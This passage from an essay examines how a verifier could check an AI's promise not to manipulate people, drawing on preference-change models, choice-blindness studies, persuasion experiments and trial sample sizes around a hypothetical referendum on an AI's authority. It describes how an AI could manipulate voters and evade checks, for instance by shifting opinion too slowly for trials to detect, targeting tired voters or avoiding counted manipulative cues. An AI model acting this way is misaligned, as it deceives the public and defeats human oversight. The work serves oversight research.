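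An ordinary model of this type has a single reward function, but this one has a reward function for each θ. The AI's actions help determine the next θ, so the AI can change the standard by which the person will judge it.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy π influences a person if it alters the probable path of their cognitive states compared with doing nothing:

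P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

This definition is neutral, so a good maths teacher influences her pupils as much as a propagandist influences his readers.

In the paper's main example, Bob starts in a "natural" state and would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy material, which puts or keeps him in an "influenced" state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the conspiracy material at −100 when he is in his natural state and at +100 when he is influenced.

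Now suppose the AI maximises momentary approval, with each step scored by the Bob who exists at that step. If it influences him at every one of H steps, it earns −100 once and +100 every time after that:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Suppose doing nothing scores zero. Influence loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two, gains 100 over three and gains 800 over ten, so an AI planning for more than two steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The result would be the same if doing nothing scored 10 a step. Yet natural Bob would score the ten steps with influence at −1,000, or −100 each, while influenced Bob would score them at +1,000.

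Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of models in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. An AI that maximises momentary approval will move the person to the second state if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average score there exceeds, by some margin, any it could achieve in the first. Shorter planning would not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gains approval immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system would still be rewarded for using it.

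Carroll and colleagues object to defending the AI on the grounds that Bob ends up with far more approval than disapproval. That defense adds up scores from different versions of Bob as if they used the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether this is valid. If natural Bob lowered his score for the first step to −10,000 to show how much he minded, influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

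### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

If different versions of Bob disagree, a designer has to decide which one the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Influences him if it plans for more than two steps | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
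| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Influences him, even in a single step | Ignores the objections of his earlier selves |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions of Bob likely to exist at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people beyond their natural course |
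| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the AI must leave his natural course unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves little room for teaching or therapy |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is at that step, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone, or keeps influencing him if he is already influenced | Permits clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer trusts | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
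| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could exist | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward can fail even though the AI apparently gains nothing by changing someone's preferences, since the new ones will not count. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate each step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet without the AI.

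The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), admits a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. It then excludes any policy if another admissible policy is better for some version and no worse for the others. This allows influence that every version welcomes. But any version, even one that nobody would trust, can veto a policy, and in Bob's case inaction is the only policy left.

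Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their handful of simple invented cases prove that the objectives can fail but don't show how often they would, and a designer might accept one that rarely failed. They also grant that people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and are cautiously optimistic that AI could too. But their model is of a designer who knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change, and a verifier would know much less.

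### One set of numbers, two stories

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once she has exercised, she will want the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and objects.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same structure as Bob's, with two cognitive states, two actions, and the same transitions and scores. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But any rule based only on the states, transitions and scores must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. If there is a correct answer in each case, preference data alone may not be enough to find it.

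Someone who thinks it paternalistic to nudge Diana could avoid the problem by leaving both people alone, and Carroll and colleagues accept that her case is debatable. But that position is harder to accept if it also means giving up every lesson or course of therapy that a person resists at first and is grateful for later.

A stronger reply is that the model omits the facts that matter. The conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, so including these facts would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions, though they doubt that anyone could correct them all in practice. The reply is mildly encouraging for verifiers, because it suggests examining what the AI told people and how it changed their minds, as well as their preferences.

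Choices have a similar limitation. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observers cannot work out both what people want and how rational they are from people's behaviour without making assumptions about values. A vote for the AI could come from a voter who wants what she will get, or from one who wants something else and has reasoned badly.

Later work has mostly described the problem in more detail. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements drift as they answer questions. This may happen because they have stopped thinking about all the information, or because they are still working out what they believe. The paper argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and perhaps ignore the others, which requires knowing the mechanism behind each change.

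Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on the AI. It should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and it should lead to a course of events that they endorse at the end. It should cap the size and speed of any change in their preferences relative to a baseline. It should also avoid making them more mistaken about relevant facts, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

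The factual limit would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories were false. It would protect the nurse less, because everything the AI told her was true. Requiring final endorsement would protect neither of them from a manipulator who could change what they endorsed, and a manipulator who worked slowly could stay under the cap on speed. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their list is only one possible set, and that the problem is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

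### The thirty points in the referendum

Carroll and colleagues expect their model to extend to groups, with the public's combined preferences replacing Bob's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines, at the group level, how an AI's alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people.

A referendum on the AI's authority uses the preferences people hold on polling day, which is already a choice about whose judgement counts. This is close to final reward, the objective that restricts an AI least. Of 100 voters, 40 might support wider authority all along, 30 oppose it all along, and 30 switch from opposing it in year one to supporting it in year ten. The proposal would fail by 60 votes to 40 on their year-one preferences and pass by 70 to 30 on their year-ten preferences. Counting only the earlier preferences would disregard anything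 the switchers had learned from ten years of good hospitals.

A seemingly fairer baseline, the preferences people would have had without the AI, is ambiguous because the AI runs the hospitals. Without it, the hospitals might have closed, gone back to human managers, or continued under an AI that never discussed politics, and support might have differed in each case. For a promise about manipulation, the AI that never discusses politics seems the best comparison, since good hospitals are a fair reason to support whoever runs them. This comparison would still miss manipulation if the AI timed changes in hospital queues to influence the vote.

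Opinion polls have the same weakness as Bob's and Diana's scores. The 30 switchers would oppose the change at first and be glad of it later whether the AI earned their support or manipulated them. More frequent polls might show when opinion shifted, but the verifier would still need to know why.

The most useful precaution would probably be a public register of meta-preferences. Before the agreement began, people would record which methods of influencing their views they accepted. Voters might accept published waiting times and open debate, for example, but refuse political messages timed to reach them when they were tired. The register would not restrict their conclusions, so they could still change their minds about the AI as often as they liked, and the verifier could compare the AI's methods with the rules they had set.

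The register would contain answers from people who had never encountered such an AI, and it would not represent children too young to complete it. Voters might also want to relax it in the sixth year because they had come to like the AI's late-night reminders, and the verifier would then have to find out how that preference had formed.

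## What people say about influences on themselves

Asking people is the easiest check a verifier could make. Before the referendum, it could ask every voter "Has the AI manipulated you?" and have the answers within a week. The answers would be useful only if voters knew what had influenced them and were willing to say so. Psychologists have tested for about fifty years whether people know what influences them, mostly on students and passers-by, and with influences far cruder than those a superintelligent AI could devise.

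### Sincere explanations that are wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually all said no.

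Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that is closer to the referendum case. High school students gave their opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed it in small groups with a fellow student whom the researchers had secretly given arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing turned against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. On average, these students remembered originally opposing busing, and no student said that the discussion had changed their mind. If voters' memories work the same way, some of the 30 in every hundred who switched sides over ten years would tell a verifier that they had always wanted the AI to have more authority.

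Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by naming a cause that seems plausible, not by looking inward. They are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. For example, the feel of the fabric seems a plausible reason to prefer one pair of stockings, but the pair's position does not.

The same habit of naming a plausible cause also produces false alarms. When students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. A run of news stories about manipulative AIs would likewise give voters a plausible cause to name, whether or not the AI had influenced them.

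These were small studies, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which mental processes people cannot observe in themselves, and found signs of genuine self-knowledge when they reanalysed a related experiment. So people are probably not always wrong about what influences them. But they can give a sincere, fluent and wrong explanation within minutes of making a choice, and a verifier who has only their answers cannot tell when they are wrong.

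### Defending answers they never gave

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for a different one and see whether the person notices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes the researchers then presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. Participants often failed to notice and readily explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down.

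Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A paper slip carrying some of the statements covered their opposites on the first page of the form. When participants turned that page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

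Participants corrected about 47 per cent of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Many who missed a reversal went on to argue for the reversed answer. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and by their ratings 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally against their own original view at least once. Participants noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed nearly a third when their original answer had been a 1 or a 9.

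Detection rates vary a good deal with the procedure. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered answers to a political survey during a Swedish election, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected 12 per cent of the alterations in an experiment on paper and 41 per cent in one on a computer. The paper tentatively suggests that people are familiar with computer errors but don't expect answers on a paper form to change. People may notice a change more readily when they have an ordinary explanation for it.

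People who noticed that an answer was wrong rarely suspected manipulation. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people in Argentina spotted 40 per cent of the altered answers they discussed, and those who noticed a discrepancy thought it was their own mistake. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61 per cent of the altered answers, but only 8 of the 54 suspected any manipulation. A verifier who counted only accusations of manipulation would have missed most of what these people noticed.

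Changes made this way can last at least a week. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 150 people on a university campus, 10 of whom were left out of the analysis. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet, which secretly moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants then read their answers out, and the other half also gave reasons for them. Participants corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers. A week later, they rated the same statements on paper. Where they had accepted an alteration, 41 per cent of their new answers were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers, compared with 12 per cent where the tablet had altered nothing. A repeat with 232 people gave 47 and 17 per cent.

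Those figures may exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they had held less confidently, and such opinions might have drifted anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the unaltered ones, since the tablet altered a random selection. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers had shifted 12 or 13 points more than the others a few minutes later. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The change is modest, but it came from a single short session in which nobody gave the participants any arguments.

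People who accepted an altered answer seem to have been swayed partly by arguments they supplied themselves. Those who had to give reasons for the answer moved about 10 points further in the next few minutes than those who only read it out. A verifier who asked voters to defend their support for the AI at length might therefore strengthen an opinion that the AI had planted.

Other results are more reassuring. None of the Argentine participants who had named a preferred presidential candidate changed their voting intention. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that swapping faces changed people's preferences, but that the effect was gone a week later.

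An AI adviser could use the same trick by falsely telling a voter, "Last year you told me you wanted this." Voters could catch the lie if someone had kept their original answers where the AI could not edit them.

### Writing assistants and flattery

Opinionated writing assistants can influence people without misreporting anything they said. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey moved the same way. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that such shifts often happen without users noticing the model's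 influence.

The language models of that time were weak by current standards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues have since run two experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, and their survey answers again moved towards the assistant's position. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

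Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. The researchers warned some people before they wrote and others afterwards, but both groups' attitudes still shifted. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. This is discouraging for any plan to protect voters by warning them that the AI may be biased.

The suggestions had less effect when participants saw them as ordinary text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence came from participants incorporating the assistant's views into their own writing, much as the views of Strandberg's participants shifted further when they had to give reasons. A voter who drafts a letter to a newspaper with the AI's help may believe more of it afterward and remember it as her own work.

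Users can be more satisfied with an AI that influences them for the worse. Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one as advisers on personal conflicts. People who had used the flattering one rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

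Some of these people may have been right not to apologise. But like the nurse, they decided without much of the relevant information, and they were pleased with the system that had left it out. A verifier who judged the two systems by user ratings, which companies also collect from everyday use, would have chosen the flattering one.

### "Many people would, but not me"

People are often readier to believe that an influence works on others than on themselves. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1966 experiment in which participants took a dummy pill before receiving electric shocks. The researchers told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which are common reactions to shocks. These participants tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Only 3 of the 12 said they had made that connection. When the researchers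 explained the theory, participants typically replied that it was very interesting and that many people probably did think that way, but that they had not.

Researchers who study mass media call a similar pattern the third-person effect. Because of it, many more voters would probably answer yes to "Has the AI manipulated other voters?" than to "Has the AI manipulated you?" A verifier could not treat either figure as a measure of manipulation. The gap would show only that many voters think they are harder to fool than their neighbours.

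People sometimes fail to recognise an influence on others as well as on themselves. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. When they described their experiments to a new group, people predicted that the presence of other witnesses would not affect them or anyone else. People can recognise an influence on others only if it seems plausible to them, and a superintelligent AI might well use methods that seem implausible.

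### Questions people can answer

People sometimes notice these influences. Strandberg's participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and those who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking caught more of them. Most users of the biased writing assistants were unaware of being influenced, but a minority may have noticed. In a country of millions, even a small minority could produce many reports.

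A verifier could also ask voters easier questions, about facts, and work out the influence itself. The shoppers in the stocking study could see which pair was on the right, but they did not know that its position had affected them. A weekly diary might ask whether the AI had mentioned the referendum, at what time, whether the person had just finished work, and what the AI had said against the proposal. The nurse could answer all of this without believing that anything was wrong. If night workers across the country reported that the subject came up at seven in the morning, and day workers reported late in the evening, the verifier would see a pattern that no single voter could.

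Asking often also relies less on memory than asking one general question after ten years, which matters if voters misremember their old opinions as the busing students did. The order of the questions matters too. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that about 10 per cent of adolescents in one experiment noticed a swap at the time, but more than half later said they had. Some may have kept quiet about a real suspicion, while others may have persuaded themselves afterwards that they had noticed. In their park survey, Hall and colleagues began with general questions about the form, then asked whether anything had seemed odd, and revealed the trick only at the end. A verifier should use the same order so that the early questions do not suggest the answers.

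Voters might also know that the AI has influenced them but prefer not to say so, particularly if it runs their hospital. Anonymous forms would help, as would a list experiment, a survey method that conceals each person's answer even from the interviewer. Half of the sample, picked at random, sees four harmless statements and says only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "The AI has pressed me about the vote." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.0, about 10 per cent of people agree with the fifth statement. The method needs a large sample to give a precise figure, and it can uncover only what people already know.

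Contentment is weak evidence that the AI is keeping its promise, but a detailed complaint is stronger evidence that it is not. If the nurse says that the AI raised the referendum after each of her last six night shifts and never mentioned the stopped benefits, the verifier can check her account against the transcripts, which would rarely match it if the AI were honest. A complaint was mild evidence of freedom in the invented survey, but people there answered one general question and gave no details to check. Regret can also be informative, because a supporter who says she felt rushed into her vote has less reason to invent the story than an opponent who lost.

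A verifier should still treat complaints as reasons to investigate rather than as proof, since the students who blamed the power saw were sincere but mistaken. A fall in complaints would not by itself show that manipulation had decreased. If the number dropped from 5,000 a year to 500, the AI might have stopped approaching tired voters, or it might have learned to approach only those who would never notice.

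## Randomised experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

A randomised experiment can show that an AI changed people's minds even if none of them noticed. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to the AI or do something else, then ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups similar in age, politics, tiredness and anything else that might affect their answers, including things nobody thought to measure. Suppose average support for widening the AI's authority is 56 on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the AI and 50 among the rest. If chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, the AI probably caused it.

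Participants only have to say what they think now. They don't have to know why they think it, which is what the shoppers in the stocking study got wrong. But the result describes groups, so a verifier might learn that talking to the AI raised support by 6 points on average and still not know whether it changed the nurse's view.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports what is probably the closest existing test of a non-manipulation term. Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India).

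Participants first rated their view of a policy, or their preference between two investment funds or two food supplements. A lottery then put about a third of them in each of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the AI had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- Non-explicit steering: the AI had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
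- Static cards: participants turned over cards with arguments that also favoured one side, and talked to no AI.

Afterwards, participants gave a new rating and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or committing bonus money to their choice. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The percentages below are calculated from the study's combined counts for all three countries. "Strengthened" means people who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" means people who began on the other side crossed to the promoted side.

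| Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering | Significant difference between the AI conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
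| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In public policy and finance, the AI usually changed more minds than the cards did. Even without instructions to manipulate, it switched about 14 more people than the cards did for every 100 who began on the other side of a policy question. The cards were also one-sided, so the AI's full effect may be larger than these comparisons show.

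The AI did much worse in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards may have made it less engaging, and that cards written as customer reviews may have been unusually convincing. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a verifier could not assume that results from one country would hold in another.

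### What a count of manipulative cues is worth

A second AI model checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or disparaging an out-group, attempts to make people doubt the information around them, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the AI's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

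The extra cues may still have had an effect. With roughly 500 people in each group, the 3-point gap in switching could reflect a true gap of as much as 9 points. The explicitly steered AI also did better in all three comparisons where the difference was significant. It is safer to conclude that more than three times as many manipulative responses made the AI, at most, modestly more persuasive on policy questions.

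People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the AI's position, while two other cues, disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information, were associated with more change. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of cues and outcomes they compared. The AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

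The AI judge that counted the cues was also imperfect. It was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult ones. In simulated conversations, where another AI played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of responses under explicit steering, about twice the rate with real people. An AI instructed only to help the simulated participant decide still produced cues in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

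How useful a cue count is to a verifier depends on how the term is worded. If the term forbids manipulative techniques whether or not they work, a rate of 30.3 per cent would be strong evidence of a breach. If the verifier wants to know how far the AI moved the vote, the count is of little help. An AI trying to keep a clean record could give up appeals to fear and guilt, perhaps without losing any support. The adviser in the nurse's case would score zero, because choosing a tired listener and leaving out the stopped benefits are not among the eight cues.

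### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments suggest that AI persuades mostly through facts, or claims that sound like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations averaged nine minutes and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

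The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. An AI with ten years of someone's records might gain more from tailoring, since these models had little more than demographic details, political leanings and a short explanation of the person's view.

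Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Raters judged 81 per cent of all claims accurate, but for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to supply facts and 78 per cent when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

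A similar pattern appeared in real elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI supporting one of the two leading candidates. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that in the American experiment, conversations of about six minutes with an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points out of 100 towards her. An AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters much less. Arguments from policy and evidence worked better than arguments about personality. Nature Asia (2025) reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Unlike the nurse, these participants knew that the AI would try to persuade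 them.

These findings make a verifier's work harder, because the most effective method found so far looks like rational persuasion. Someone reading the transcripts would see evidence and argument, and would have to check each claim to find that three in ten were wrong.

### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, such as the canvassers democracies already tolerate. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinion by about 14 points. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen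 the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

Using the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them narrowed the gap slightly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage over experts therefore seems to have come from the volume of its writing.

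In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the earlier *Science* experiments, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

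Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Quiz questions allow a cleaner test of deception because they have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When the persuader pushed the right answer, people gave it 88.6 per cent of the time with Claude and 85.1 per cent with a human. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, people gave it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a human.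 Some people would have given those answers anyway, so the difference between persuaders is more informative than the raw rates. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people, but its influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

### How much stronger persuasion could become

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The 2026 experiments support his prediction if superhuman persuasion means beating expert humans in written conversation. The greater fear is that an AI could talk most people into almost anything, but nobody has shown this.

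The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives reasons to doubt that such an AI is possible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They weigh a claim against what they already believe, ask whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and consider the reasons given for it. When a claim fails these checks, they usually keep their old opinion. On this view, propaganda and advertising tend to work when they tell people something they were already inclined to accept.

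Some experimental evidence also suggests that AI persuasion has limits. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would increase its persuasive effect by only 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much by 3.2 points. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, although results varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the *Science* and *Nature* papers, Argyle calls the models persuasive but not extraordinarily so. Persuasion also requires people's attention, and researchers paid these participants to discuss politics for a quarter of an hour.

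Those who expect stronger persuasion can answer that extrapolating from model size is a mistake. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A superintelligent AI might also find methods that no current model uses. Getting people's attention may not be an obstacle either, since the nurse already talks to her adviser every night without being paid. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, though the experiments so far have mostly measured a single conversation on each issue.

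Mercier's checks may protect people less from this AI than from a stranger. One check is to trust sources with a good record, and an AI that has kept the power on for three years has an excellent one. People can withdraw that trust, as they perhaps did when Claude kept misleading them. But the quiz persuaders had to mislead people about half of the time. An AI that was truthful about everything except the referendum would give people far fewer chances to catch it.

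These experiments show what current systems can do in text, with strangers, in a few minutes. They don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive a superintelligent AI could be, or show that it would be irresistible. In the referendum case, a small effect could decide the result. If honest government had brought support to 48 per cent, an AI that could add 3 points would win the vote.

### The smallest shift a trial could find

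Small shifts are hard to detect because people's opinions differ so much. Suppose that a verifier measures support on a 100-point scale and that scores have a standard deviation of 30, meaning that they typically lie about 30 points from the average. The verifier accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the AI has had no effect, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the power of the test) of finding a true shift of one point. The number of people needed in each group is:

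n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 1² ≈ 14,100

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the power. The factor of 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' averages. The last number is the shift the verifier hopes to find. The formula squares it, so finding a shift one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. Finding a shift of 0.1 points would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

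Measuring opinions before and after, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2026, reduces these numbers because much of the variation between people exists before the experiment starts. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.8, the verifier needs 36 per cent as many people, or about 5,100 per group to detect a shift of one point and 509,000 to detect a tenth of a point. The second figure is still far larger than the groups in any experiment described here.

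An AI that knew these numbers could make its influence hard to detect by working slowly. Suppose it raised support by 0.1 points a month, and the verifier ran a new trial every month, comparing 14,100 randomly chosen people kept away from the AI for that month with 14,100 others. Each trial would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising the alarm, barely more than the 5 per cent chance if the AI were doing nothing. Over ten years, the verifier could expect about seven alarms if the AI were manipulating people and six if it were not. If none of the effect faded, average support would have risen by 12 points over the same period.

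Pooling the monthly trials would help the verifier, but reaching 1.4 million people per group would take more than eight years. Keeping the same people away from the AI for the whole period would require far fewer people. After ten years the gap would be 12 points, and about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

### When everyone has been exposed

Finding those 100 people may be the hardest part. The AI runs public services, so an unexposed control group would need separate hospitals and perhaps a separate power supply for ten years. Few people would agree to this, and those who did would probably distrust the AI more than their neighbours do. If the verifier used these volunteers as the control group, the comparison would lose the benefit of random assignment. The verifier could assign volunteers to the two groups by lottery, but the result might not apply to people who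 didn't volunteer.

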